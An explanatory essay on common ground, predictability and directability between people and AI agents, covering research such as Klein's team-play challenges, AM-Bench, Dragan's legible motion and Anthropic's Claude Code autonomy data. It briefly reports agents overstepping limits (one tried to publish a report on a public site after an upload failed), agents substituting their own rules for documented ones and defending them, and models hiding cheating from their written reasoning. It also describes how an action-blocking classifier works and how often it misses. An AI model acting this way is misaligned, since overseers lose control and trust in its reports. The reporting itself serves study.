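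The mistake then spreads because A interprets later events based on the false belief. When Dave confirmed that he had received the materials from Veronica, Gary became more confident. If the agent reports that it has removed 4,000 accounts, the developer may read "removed" as "archived" and discover the mistake only when a customer asks for an old invoice. Gary was luckier because he stopped by the day before Dave left, was surprised to find him still pulling materials together, and went through the slides with him.

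Klein and colleagues doubted that having the recipient report back what she understood would generally solve this problem. Veronica would have mentioned the text file only if she had been unsure about it, and then she would have asked. They thought Gary would have done better to explain his purpose, which was for Dave to run the same programme in Vienna. For the same reason, the developer would do well to tell the agent that her team sometimes has to restore old accounts.

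Questions can also fail to bring out what a partner knows. In a flight simulation, the crew suspected a faulty fuel gauge, but fuel was leaking from one wing. The captain asked the first officer, who was flying, whether he was having any trouble. The aircraft was handling badly, but he said no because he was managing to keep it level. The crew needed another ten minutes to establish that the leak was real.

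The same breakdown occurs with machines. In a simulator study by Sarter and Woods, pilots entered altitude limits for an approach and then changed the runway. They could reasonably expect the limits to stay in force, as they would with a human colleague. Instead, the system deleted them, and the only sign was that two indications disappeared from the display. Of 18 experienced pilots, four never noticed or understood what had happened. Of the 14 who did, 12 couldn't recover before the aircraft broke the limits.

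### Is common ground anything more than the interaction?

Some researchers doubt that partners have common ground at all. Nova, Sangin and Dillenbourg, in *Reconsidering Clark's Theory in CSCW*, review these doubts and defend Clark. (CSCW, computer-supported cooperative work, is the study of how groups work together through computers.) Koschmann and LeBaron looked for common ground in recorded conversations, concluded that nobody could observe it, directly or indirectly, and called it "a place without place". Arnseth and Ludvigsen objected that Clark treats communication as a way to coordinate knowledge people already have, when people work out what they think through the interaction itself.

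Nova and colleagues reply that much of common ground is observable, including explicit agreements and features of the surroundings that make the next move obvious. They also studied ten groups of three students who used tablet computers with a shared map to search their campus for a virtual object. Afterwards, the students watched a replay and explained how they had known what their teammates were doing. They most often cited the plan they had made together beforehand, followed by the messages they had exchanged.

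The critics are right that an observer can judge what partners share only from what they say and do. But the Vienna case is hard to explain without referring to what each person had in mind. A transcript would show a request for a presentation, a file and a confirmation. The problem was that Gary and Veronica meant different things by one word, which nothing in the exchange had yet revealed.

### Why a shared display is not common ground

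The US Department of Defense tried to create common ground in its command posts by giving everyone the same map. This "common operating picture" showed friendly and enemy forces, aircraft and terrain on a single display. During one exercise, a brigade commander heard about a critical event over the radio and saw it appear on the large screen. He couldn't tell whether one staff member had seen it too, so the commander radioed him to point it out.

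Klein and colleagues thought the commander was right to do a job normally left to an aide. The display showed the staff member the information but gave the commander no evidence that the staff member had reached even the first rung of the ladder. It failed Clark's second condition because it didn't indicate to each person that the other had the information. A common picture can still help people compare their understanding of events, but they have to make the comparison themselves.

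The same applies when a user and an agent both have access to a folder of documents. The user can see that the relevant file is there, but not whether the agent has opened it or how it interpreted the contents.

### How often do AI agents ask?

Early chatbots did little grounding. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023) simulated conversations from three datasets with GPT-3.5 and compared the model's turns with what people had said. The model's turns contained 64.3% fewer follow-up questions on average, and on one dataset 84.8% fewer requests for clarification. The model also tended not to ask in the same places as people. These figures describe systems several generations old, but they showed later researchers what to look for.

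In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested newer agents on 48 computer tasks that involved using tools. They wrote seven versions of each task. One was complete, and the other six left the goal, the context or the constraints either ambiguous or missing. They ran five models, including two versions of GPT-5.6, in four harnesses, which are the software around a model that supplies its context and runs its tools. They made three attempts at every combination, for a total of 20,160 runs.

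An agent completed a task if it produced the required result, and complied if it kept to the constraints in the full version of the task. It succeeded if it did both. The agents could ask questions, but nobody answered. To estimate how much answers would have helped, Huang and colleagues took every run in which the agent asked a question and replaced its result with the same system's average result on the full version of the task.

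| Version of the task | Completed | Complied | Succeeded | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | n/a |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraint ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
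| Constraint missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

When the goal was missing, agents seldom finished, but some had sensibly stopped to ask. Answering their questions would have nearly tripled their success rate. When a constraint was missing, agents finished as often as they did with full information, but every finished run violated that constraint. Answering questions would have made little difference here because the agents rarely asked any.

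A missing constraint creates the conditions for the Fundamental Common Ground Breakdown. The user knows a rule, the agent doesn't, and nothing in the request suggests there is a rule to ask about. It would be unfair to blame the agents for breaking rules nobody had given them, but the zero shows why a user shouldn't assume an agent knew the rules just because it finished the job smoothly and asked no questions. Huang and colleagues advise users to state permitted actions and data access first.

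How often agents asked questions depended heavily on the harness. Across the six incomplete versions, they asked in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs in three of the harnesses and in 26.6% in the fourth. Average rates varied about twice as much between harnesses as between models, although most of the variation between harnesses came from the fourth. Developers can therefore get agents to ask more often by changing the harness, without waiting for a better model.

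Asking more often isn't always better, because needless questions waste the user's time, and deciding when a question is worth asking is a problem in itself. *CONTRA* (2026) accounts for this by testing coding agents on 80 complete tasks as well as 419 incomplete ones. An agent may ask up to five questions, and any question about a complete task lowers its precision score.

### When the user doesn't know either

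Asking the user works only if the user knows the answer. In *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 100 real sessions between people and coding agents. In 56% of the sessions, the first instruction left out requirements that later proved necessary. Of the useful requirements that users added later, 52% could have been inferred from the project.

In their main example, an online checkout keeps timing out, so the user asks for a module that retries the payment. The logs show that most of the timed-out payments had gone through and only the confirmation was lost. An agent that follows the instruction literally will charge customers twice. In the Vienna case, Gary knew about the handouts all along, but here neither party knows at the start that the payments went through. The agent can find this out by checking the logs.

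Liu and colleagues built 64 software and research tasks on this pattern, each with five requirements. The agents could read the project's files, run experiments and question a simulated user who knew only part of what was needed. Given the full specification, the eight leading models in the study met all five requirements in 61% to 83% of tasks. With the partial instruction, they did so in only 3% to 28% of tasks on their first attempt, with GPT-5.6 Sol falling from 64% to 11%.

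After each failed attempt, the simulated user described a visible consequence, such as a customer's double charge. Even after four attempts, the best model reached only 62.5%. Agents often fixed the reported problem without finding the rule behind it. They also did worse on research tasks than on software tasks. Running a program often reveals that it breaks an unstated rule, but a badly controlled experiment runs without errors.

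Agents told to treat the instruction as evidence of what the user needed met 16 to 34 percentage points more of the requirements on the first attempt than agents told to follow it literally. Having agents write a plan first lowered the rate of complete success for two of the three models tested and did not raise it for the third.

An assistant's share of building common ground includes finding things out as well as asking questions. Under the principle of least collaborative effort, it shouldn't ask the user for anything it could easily look up. It should ask about what only the user can know, and tell the user when the records contradict the request.

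### Can a person and a model build a shared language?

When two people describe the same objects to each other repeatedly, they usually settle on short names for them. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested whether a person and a model do the same. A Helper could see a target pattern of four pieces, and a Worker had to build it from a set of 24 similar-looking pieces. They communicated by text. After a practice round, they solved four puzzles in which the same pieces recurred in different arrangements.

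Forty people took part, each paired with GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. Half played the Helper and half the Worker. In half of the pairs, the Helper received a picture of the Worker's progress whenever the Worker reported a move. The study included no human pairs, so Poelitz and colleagues compared the results with earlier experiments that did.

Pairs with a shared view solved significantly more puzzles. Human pairs normally get more accurate with practice, but neither group did. In earlier experiments, people who couldn't see each other's work made up for it by talking more and checking more often. Here, pairs without a shared view used about as many words as the others, but they asked for clarification less often and corrected each other less.

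Two sessions in the logs may explain why. In one, a person asked whether a move was right, and the model replied that it couldn't see the board and went on to the next piece. In the other, a person had the model rotate a piece 90 degrees. In the next puzzle, the model placed the same piece the wrong way round again, and the person had to repeat the correction.

The model also kept repeating full descriptions, such as "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern", where people soon said "the checkerboard". Their language did converge somewhat, but mainly because people adapted to the model. It referred to pieces by identification numbers that its software needed, and people started using them too, though this sometimes meant they had to remember which number belonged to which piece.

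These results apply to one fairly old model with one set of prompts, and Poelitz and colleagues expect newer models to behave differently. They also cite Wu and colleagues (2025), who found that collaboration improved when models were adapted to do more grounding. People may need to change as well. In an earlier study by Corti and Gillespie, people were less willing to repair misunderstandings when they thought their partner was an AI.

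A more basic objection, which Poelitz and colleagues take seriously, is that a model might learn to perform all the acts of grounding without sharing any understanding. A model that reuses a person's words may only be continuing a pattern in the text, and a question it asks may only be a habit from training. Their test therefore requires the pair to build the right pattern, because an agent can say "got it" without having understood but is much less likely to place the correct four pieces out of 24 by accident.

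Solving one puzzle doesn't prove that partners understand each other, because a shared view lets them fix mistakes by looking. The rotated piece is a better test. If a model applies a correction in a new situation without a reminder, its partner can build on that correction, regardless of how the model works internally. GPT-4.1 failed this test in the session described.

### Memory and instruction files

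Developers now give agents some of this lasting knowledge in writing. Many coding agents start each session by reading an instruction file where a team can record its conventions and prohibitions. This file can supply part of what people bring to a joint activity. Some assistants also save notes from earlier conversations, which can supply part of the activity's history. The developer in the database example could have written once, in an instruction file, that agents must archive accounts before deleting them.

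Writing a rule down doesn't ensure that an agent will follow it. Liu and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts from their experiment, including some by weaker models. In 25 of them, the main problem was that the agent replaced a rule documented in the project with one of its own, then defended its version across several attempts. In another 21, the agent never fixed a violation that its own test had shown. Like the brigade commander's staff member, these agents had access to the information.

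Harness developers can help by keeping requirements in front of the model throughout a long task, as Huang and colleagues recommend, and by making it easy for the agent to ask before taking a step that depends on something unresolved. The agent can also name the rule it is applying. For example, reporting that it archived the accounts under the team's retention policy before deleting them gives the user something to check, unlike just reporting "done".

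A further risk of saved notes is that the user may not remember what they contain or may have changed her mind since. Clark describes a father who leaves his son a note to say he will be home at six. The son never reads it, and the father never gets a note the son has left about the same thing. Both expect the father at six and think they have an understanding, but neither has good grounds for thinking so. A user who relies on an instruction file that the agent hasn't read is in the father's position, even if the agent happens to do the right thing this time.

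## Can people and AI agents predict each other?

Common ground also helps partners predict each other's actions. In a relay race, the waiting runner starts accelerating before the baton reaches her, so she has to judge when her teammate will arrive. The coach can't time the exchange for them. Klein and colleagues point out that she should study his form as he approaches and consider a slower start if he looks tired. Most joint work is less hurried, but a person whose next step depends on her partner's still can't plan it without some idea of what the partner will do and how long it will take.

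Parties that share a script, such as the usual order of steps in a surgical operation, know what the others should be doing and when. The script also makes inaction informative. If a scout has orders to radio as soon as he sees the enemy, his silence suggests that he has seen nothing (or, as with Tambe's crashed scout, that he can no longer transmit). People who have worked together for years also develop their own habits and private signals. An organisation with high staff turnover can't rely on that kind of experience, so it writes procedures that let colleagues predict what a newcomer will do.

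People also ask themselves what they would do in their partner's place. Klein and colleagues thought this reasonable in many settings, though less powerful than imagining events from the partner's point of view. They warned that asking what you would do usually doesn't work when the partner is a machine.

### The altitude limits that disappeared

The pilots who lost their altitude limits had made a prediction that would have been right about a human colleague. In *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, Sarter and Woods (2000) studied these pilots in full simulated flights of the Airbus A320, one of the most highly automated airliners of the time.

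A pilot is preparing to descend. Air traffic control clears him for an instrument landing on runway 24 Left and gives him altitude limits for several points along the way. He enters these into the flight automation. Soon after, the controllers move him to the parallel runway, 24 Right, because of an equipment failure. He enters the change, and the automation acknowledges it and begins to act on the new target.

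The altitude limits still apply, whichever of the two runways he uses, but his entry has deleted them. Unless he notices that two indications have disappeared from the display and intervenes, the aircraft will fly through the limits as it descends.

Only two of the 18 pilots caught the problem in time. A missing indication means little to someone who doesn't know how the system behaves, in this case that changing the runway resets the approach.

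The software was consistent, since the same entry would have had the same effect on every flight. But consistency makes a machine predictable only to people who know the rule it follows. Garmin's *Updating the Arrival Runway* (2026), a page from a manual for pilots, now states a similar rule: when the pilot changes the arrival runway, the system removes any earlier changes to the arrival's waypoints, such as a holding pattern. Pilots who have read this can plan for it if they remember it during a late runway change.

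Sarter and Woods concluded that automation surprises still happened on this newer aircraft. Pilots seemed to face more situations where they could intervene too late or not at all, possibly because the system acted more independently and its functions were more tightly linked.

### When a machine adapts

People readily hand a task to a simple mechanism whose workings they can see, but Klein and colleagues observed that they are naturally reluctant to trust a complex software agent as much. The flexibility that lets an agent handle unusual situations also makes it harder to predict. The same trade-off appears when a machine adapts to its user. Klein argued that the more a system takes the initiative in adapting to its operator's way of working, the less willing the operator may be to adapt in return, because the changes are confusing.

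Suppose an assistant starts shortening its reports because the user usually skims them. The reports are now closer to what she seemed to want, but when one contains no warnings, she can no longer be sure whether everything went well or the assistant left the warnings out.

Designers can make at least part of an agent's behaviour predictable by setting limits that it can't change. In the early 2000s, some researchers were working on software that would adjust such limits automatically as circumstances changed. Klein and colleagues accepted that this would make agents somewhat less predictable, and they expected the component that adjusted the limits to have its own gaps in competence.

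The trade-off between adaptability and predictability isn't absolute. If the A320's software had taken account of why the pilot entered the altitude limits, it would have been both more adaptable and easier to predict. Adaptation causes trouble mainly when the partner can't tell what the machine is adapting to. Members of an experienced human team adapt all the time, but they can usually follow each other because they saw the same events and know how their colleagues tend to respond.

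### Predictable and legible movement

In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguished predictability from legibility, two properties that people often confuse, and showed that they can conflict. A movement is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. It is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer the goal from it quickly and confidently.

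Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, compare legible and predictable motion to handwriting. People make some effort to write legibly when someone else has to read the result, but in a diary they use their usual scrawl, which is what their friends would predict. Predictability depends on inferring actions from a known goal, and legibility depends on inferring the goal from actions. Someone who knows that a friend wants coffee expects her to pour beans into the grinder, while someone who sees her pouring the beans infers that she wants coffee.

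In the mathematical model, the observer expects the robot to move efficiently. *C* is the cost of a path in the observer's eyes, which might simply be its length. The path the observer expects from the start *S* to a known goal *G* is the one with the lowest cost, and the predictability of any path ξ falls off exponentially as its cost rises:

predictability(ξ) = exp(−*C*[ξ])

For legibility, the observer has seen only the movement from *S* to some intermediate point *Q* and picks the most probable goal. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each goal depends on how likely it seemed beforehand, *P*(*G*), and on how well it explains the movement so far:

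*P*(*G* | *S*→*Q*) ∝ *P*(*S*→*Q* | *G*) *P*(*G*)

*P*(*S*→*Q* | *G*) ∝ exp(−*C*[*S*→*Q*]) × ∫exp(−*C*[*Q*→*G*]) ÷ ∫exp(−*C*[*S*→*G*])

The first integral covers every path from *Q* to the goal *G*, and the second covers every path from the start to *G*. If we count only the lowest-cost path in each, the second line reduces to exp(−*d*), where the detour *d* is the extra cost of reaching *G* by way of *Q* instead of going straight there.

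Suppose, using invented numbers, that a green object and a red object are each 10 units from a robot's hand and 6 units from each other. Paths are scored by distance, and shorter is better. The robot is reaching for the green object, but the observer at first considers both objects equally likely targets.

| Partway through the reach | Straight path | Path that bends away from red |
|---|---|---|
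| Distance moved so far | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| Shortest remaining distance to green | 6.0 | 5.7 |
| Shortest remaining distance to red | 7.1 | 8.3 |
| Detour if the goal is green | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Detour if the goal is red | 1.1 | 3.2 |
| Probability the observer gives to green | 75% | 93% |

The bent path reveals the goal sooner, but it is 10.6 units long instead of 10, so its predictability score is only 55% of the straight path's. With only one object on the table, this conflict would disappear, because the straight path would already reveal the goal.

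A robot can confuse people by exaggerating its movements too much. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, limited how far a robot's path could stray from what observers expected and tested the paths on people new to the robot. Legibility rose significantly within the limit, but beyond it the movement became confusing and people were significantly less confident that they knew what the robot was doing. Dragan (2015), in *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, studied people and a robot doing a physical task together. The results suggested that predictable and legible movement improved their performance, made the work more fluent, and increased people's trust and comfort.

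An AI agent's first steps often don't show what it intends to do, just as the start of a reach between two objects doesn't show which one is the target. A coding agent that opens the payment module may be about to correct one line or rewrite the whole file. It can remove the ambiguity by stating its goal, but only if the statement is accurate. In AISI's tests, models that cheated often left this out of their written reasoning.

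The model also assumes that the robot has an accurate measure of what the observer considers efficient, and Dragan and Srinivasa regard finding the right *C* for each observer as a key challenge. For a robot arm, it is reasonable to guess that observers expect a short path. It is much harder to say what people expect of a language model, or whether they are right to expect it.

### Two agents with the same score

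When people delegate a whole task, they mostly need to predict whether the result will be right. For example, two agents might each fail 20 of 100 tasks. One fails at random. The other fails only on the 20 tasks that involve converting between time zones, and its user, who knows this, can predict which results will be wrong.

A user who wants to catch every failure has to check 20 of the first agent's results or do those tasks herself. She has to check all 100 of the second agent's results, because any of them could be wrong. If she had time for only 20 checks, she would find four of its failures on average and miss 16. A benchmark would score both agents at 80%.

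The first agent's advantage depends on how narrow the category is. If its 20 failures were scattered among 50 tasks that involved dates of any kind, the user would have to check 50 results. If she didn't know that dates were the problem, she would have to check everything, just as with the second agent.

Real models are somewhere between the two. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, grouped into sets of four closely related questions. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They built the sets only around questions where a leading model's failure would look absurd, so the test measures fairly directly how often models defy people's expectations.

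The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required consistent success, across repeated tries and all the related questions in a set, the average fell to 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. All five scored 100% when one success in four tries was enough, so they were able to do the tasks but didn't do them every time. Some smaller and cheaper models did far worse, and in the worst case the gap between what a model could do and what it did consistently was 80 percentage points.

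These figures overstate how often a leading model fails on easy questions in general, because every set began with a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries. The test also covers only single answers. An agent working over many steps could do better by noticing its mistakes or worse by building on them.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The failures are therefore partly predictable, and a user who knows this can focus on checking answers about pictures. But the rest had other causes, and a user can't conclude from one correct answer that the model will get the next similar question right.

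### Do people know where a model will succeed?

People decide what to give a model partly on the basis of what they have seen it do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, argued that a measure of performance should take this into account. A benchmark scores a model *f* on a fixed set of questions. They instead weighted each question *x* by *h*(*x*|*f*), its share of the questions that people would choose to give that model:

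performance in use = Σ *h*(*x*|*f*) *t*(*x*, *f*(*x*))

Here *t* is 1 if the model's answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. By this measure, a model can do worse than another even if it can answer everything the other can and more. In their example, one model can do only arithmetic, and a user who tries it may correctly conclude this and use it for nothing else. Another model can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user who tries this model may conclude that it can do any mathematics. If she gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of problem, a third of its answers will be wrong.

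Vafa and colleagues studied how people generalise by asking them how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then showing them how a model had answered a different question and asking again. They collected 18,972 such judgments across 79 kinds of task. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimates. In one case, people who saw a model correctly track the positions of players in a soccer match became more confident that it would answer a nearly identical question correctly, but it got that question wrong.

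From these judgments, Vafa and colleagues estimated how well eight models matched people's expectations, on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4 scored highest (0.569) for users who would rely on any answer they thought more likely right than wrong, but lowest (0.379) for users who required 99% confidence. The best model at that level scored only 0.392, so GPT-4's last place matters less than the loss of its lead. GPT-4 could answer more questions than the others, but this didn't help cautious users judge when to trust it.

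All eight models are now old, and Vafa and colleagues thought people's expectations might change as they got to know the technology better, but one tendency seems to have lasted. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI agent's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants again carried expectations over from one task to the next. They seemed to form one overall picture of the AI instead of a separate one for each kind of work. A user with a single picture of the agent that fails only on time zones would trust it too much on those tasks and too little on the rest. The 2026 study suggests showing users a separate indicator of reliability for each kind of task.

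People also tend to assume that what is hard for them is hard for a model. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) describes experiments by Dreyfuss and Raux in which people made this assumption about language models, although it was wrong. This would explain why people are so surprised when a model fails a question they find easy.

Surprises of this kind may affect behaviour less than expected. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) compared an AI tool that made errors on easier tasks with one that made them on harder tasks. The researchers expected people to bid less to use the tool that failed on easy tasks, because they would find it less predictable. Which tasks the errors fell on affected how well people expected the tool to perform, but had no significant effect on how much they relied on it. Further analysis suggested that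 this difference mattered mainly to people who rarely read or watched anything about AI, perhaps because those who follow the subject already expect uneven abilities.

Both versions of the tool failed in a pattern that participants could learn. The experiment tested whether that pattern had to resemble human weaknesses, and apparently it didn't. Because neither version failed at random, as the second agent in the illustration did, the experiment doesn't show that people are indifferent to predictability.

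A model could also help its users by forecasting its own failures. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), researchers asked models to estimate their chances of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks and then had them attempt the tasks. The models tended to be overconfident, but most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. Estimates like these can help a user decide which results to check first, even if the percentages are too high. The models had to answer without extended reasoning in this part of the study, so the results may not apply to how people use models now.

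### How well do models forecast people?

Klein and colleagues also wanted machines to predict people. Their ideal agent would interpret a pause or a sudden burst of activity. It would also warn a pilot who was about to make a choice whose consequences he might not foresee. Few systems of the time attempted anything like this. Woods and Charles Billings doubted the value of automation that monitors a person's state and adapts to it, because machines are so much worse at coordination than people.

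Language models have much more information to work with, since users tell them in words what they want. *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations* (2026) tested how much of the rest they can anticipate. Users expressed 2.91 expectations on average, and six models tried to predict them with many more guesses than that. The models covered more expectations as they made more guesses, but even the strongest anticipated only about 40%.

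The models did much better on how an answer should be organised and presented than on whether it would work in practice, whether it complied with the relevant rules, and what reasoning the task required. An answer can therefore look the way the user hoped but still be unusable. These results fit the earlier finding that agents nearly always violated a constraint they hadn't been told about and rarely asked about it.

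Models failed to meet the same kinds of user expectations that they failed to predict. The researchers concluded that the main problem was failing to infer what users valued, more than writing poor answers. The correlation supports this but doesn't prove it, because a model that knows little about data protection law, for example, will be bad both at predicting that a user cares about it and at complying with it.

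Vafa and colleagues also tested whether a model could predict when people would change their minds. They trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on 18,480 of the judgments they had collected. Given one case where people changed their minds and one where they didn't, BERT gave the higher probability of a change to the correct case 81% of the time. GPT-4, which saw only ten examples, scored 64%. That was lower than the 69% scored by a simple formula that considered only whether the first answer was correct and whether the two questions came from the same task. So people's expectations follow patterns that a model can learn, though a generally capable model didn't learn them from a few examples.

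These were survey answers about quiz questions. Predicting what a person will do in the middle of a job is harder because her intentions change as she works and the agent's own actions affect what she does next. Sometimes the agent can find evidence of what she will want in the work itself. In the coding sessions that Liu and colleagues examined, an agent could have inferred from the project's files about half of the useful requirements that users added later.

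As models get better at such forecasts, the trade-off between adapting and being predictable will matter more. If an agent acts on a guess about its user without telling her, she has to work out what it guessed. If it tells her that it left customers' names out of a report because it assumed the report would go outside the company, she can correct the assumption and learns what to expect the next time she asks for a report.

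## Can people redirect an AI agent while it works?

Directability means that a person can change what an agent is doing while it works, for example by correcting its assumption about who will read a report. Timing also matters, because even a correct response can come too late. Klein and colleagues describe a waltz, in which each dancer has to recognise small changes in the other's posture and pressure and respond almost instantly.

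### Four ways to change course

Suppose an events manager has asked an agent to organise a two-day conference for 200 people. The agent is booking a venue, writing to speakers and drafting a programme. While it works, she might redirect it in any of four ways.

| Kind of redirection | What she tells the agent | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | Send no more invitations | Halt, and report which invitations have already gone out |
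| Correcting | The dinner is on Thursday, not Friday | Use the right day from now on, and fix the bookings and emails that gave the wrong one |
| Re-prioritising | Find hotel rooms first, because they are selling out | Put the programme aside and come back to it later |
| Renegotiating the goal | The conference has lost half its budget | Explain what is still possible and agree on a new goal with her |

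Stopping an agent is the easiest to engineer, because software can halt it even if it hasn't understood why. A correction is harder because it also applies to work the agent has already done. In the last case, the manager has given the agent a fact but no instruction, so the agent has to recognise that the old goal is out of reach.

Even a simple correction can be ambiguous. Mirsky and colleagues point out that feedback may concern one action, a mistaken idea of the goal, a general preference or the limits of acceptable help, and that agents should distinguish between these. If the manager rejects a draft email to a speaker, the agent could conclude that this email was too long, that she likes short emails, or that she wants to write to speakers herself.

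### Limits from outside the agent

In 2004, the researchers who proposed the ten challenges thought that complex agents that people could neither see into nor direct were likely to cause disaster. Their main solution was software rules called policies. In *An Ontology-Based Representation for Policy-Governed Adjustable Autonomy*, Jung, Bradshaw and colleagues describe policies as a way to regulate a system's parts while it runs, without changing the parts' code or needing their cooperation.

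For example, a policy might let the conference agent spend up to £500 without approval. Software outside the agent checks each payment and blocks any over the limit. If the agent makes some poor purchases, the manager can lower the limit to £100 while it is working. The new limit applies to the next payment whether or not the agent has understood it. The 2004 article described this as valuable because people could match an agent's freedom to how competent they thought it was.

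Myers and Morley (2001), in *Human Directability of Agents*, had already proposed that a supervisor should be able to set two kinds of policy during a task. One controls how much the agent may decide without a person, and the other recommends how it should do its work. Permission settings now do the first job and instruction files do much of the second, but only permission settings work without the agent's cooperation. An agent can ignore a line in an instruction file telling it to leave the customer database alone, but it can't get into the database if it doesn't have the password.

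Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses such limits. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), "auto mode" became the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans in August 2026. In this mode, a separate classifier checks each action and blocks those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval of individual actions. Users can switch modes during a session, and administrators can set a default for their organisation.

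The classifier is outside the agent, as the 2004 paper recommended, but it is a model that makes judgments, so it isn't as firm as a spending limit. In one of Anthropic's tests, it blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. It is also less predictable than a fixed limit, because a user can't work out in advance exactly what it will block. However, it can catch actions that nobody thought to forbid. Once at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier stopped it and asked the user what to do next. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

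External limits protect people only if people keep them in place. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let it run certain commands without asking. About 5% allowed every command, and another 43% had rules that Anthropic considers equivalent in practice. Many of them were presumably tired of approving routine steps. Auto mode ignores these very broad rules while it is on.

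### Plans that stay open

A policy can prevent an action, but it doesn't specify what the agent should do when its goal has to change. The 2004 article therefore also called for goal negotiation, which requires an agent to make clear which goals it is pursuing and which others it could pursue, so that the right people can take part in the decision. An agent that can't represent or change its goals will hinder its partners when the situation changes.

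This was a criticism of the planning software of the time, which took in a set of goals and produced a plan as though it could cover every situation. Klein and colleagues instead proposed "collaborative autonomy", in which people and machines work out in small steps what the problem is, how to solve it and how to carry out the solution. Every step stays tentative and open to negotiation. They thought this was unavoidable because even the most careful plan needs adjustment and sometimes drastic revision.

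An early example was the collaboration management agent, designed by the computer scientists James Allen and George Ferguson to coordinate teams of people, robots and software agents. It tracked the overall plan from available reports, looked for failures that were becoming more likely, and checked whether proposed changes would work. It could bring in a more capable agent when a problem was too much for one to handle, and it gave agents new tasks when the plan changed.

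Changing a plan is difficult because the members of a team have usually carried out different amounts of it by the time the change comes. Suppose the conference has to move by a week. An agent that hasn't booked the hall yet has nothing to undo, but another may already have sent 200 invitations. Allen and Ferguson's manager therefore had to support negotiation and replanning while the plan was running.

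Before starting work, many coding agents now write a plan for the user to approve or change. People seem to take these plans seriously. Anthropic found that Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of requests for permission to take a single action. This doesn't prove that people read plans more carefully, since most of the single-action requests are probably for harmless commands. But a plan shows the user where the work is heading, which is hard to see from one command.

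Collaborative autonomy requires an agent to bring decisions back to the user even after the user has approved its plan. Claude Code does this at least some of the time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the most common reason Claude Code stopped work on its own was to offer the user a choice between approaches, which accounted for 35% of those stops.

### Interruptions, messages and undo

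An agent works in a loop. The model chooses an action, and the harness runs it and returns the result to the model, which chooses the next action. An interruption halts the loop. Many harnesses also let the user send a message without halting the loop, and the model reads it when it next chooses an action. This is less disruptive, but the message can't stop a command that is already running. Mirsky and colleagues therefore want agents to allow for slow responses and actions already under way when deciding whether to act, wait or hand over control.

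Undoing an action helps when a direction comes too late to prevent it. This works well in coding because developers normally keep earlier versions of their files. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public API, which other companies use to build products, were irreversible. It gave the example of emailing a customer. The conference agent would take many such actions, because it can apologize for a mistaken invitation but can't unsend it.

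Undoing changes can also do damage, because a command that returns a project to an earlier version may erase unsaved work, including the user's own. Auto mode's classifier now checks the project's state before allowing such a command.

### How often do people step in?

Anthropic analysed how people supervised Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. It measured how often users interrupted a turn, which runs from when the agent starts working until it stops. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted about 9%. Experienced users also let the agent run without any manual approval more often. New users did this in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by their 750th session.

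Anthropic's explanation is that people start by approving each step, which gives them little reason to interrupt, and later let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but experienced users' higher interruption rate doesn't necessarily mean that they redirect the agent more. A newcomer who refuses permission for an action has also redirected the agent, and a count of interruptions may miss that.

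Claude also sorted 500,000 interruptions by cause. In the largest group, 32%, people supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People changed the requirements in only 5%.

People therefore interrupted Claude Code much more often to correct it than to renegotiate what they wanted. One reason may be that the median turn lasted only about 45 seconds, so users who changed their minds could usually wait for the agent to finish. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. In turns that long, a user who waits may let the agent spend another half-hour on the wrong thing.

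Between August and December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic's staff intervened per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The agent apparently needed less redirection, but this doesn't show that it got better at taking direction when it did need it.

### Does a correction last?

Interruption counts show how often people try to redirect an agent. To know whether the attempts worked, we would need to see what the agent did next and whether it was still following the new direction many steps later.

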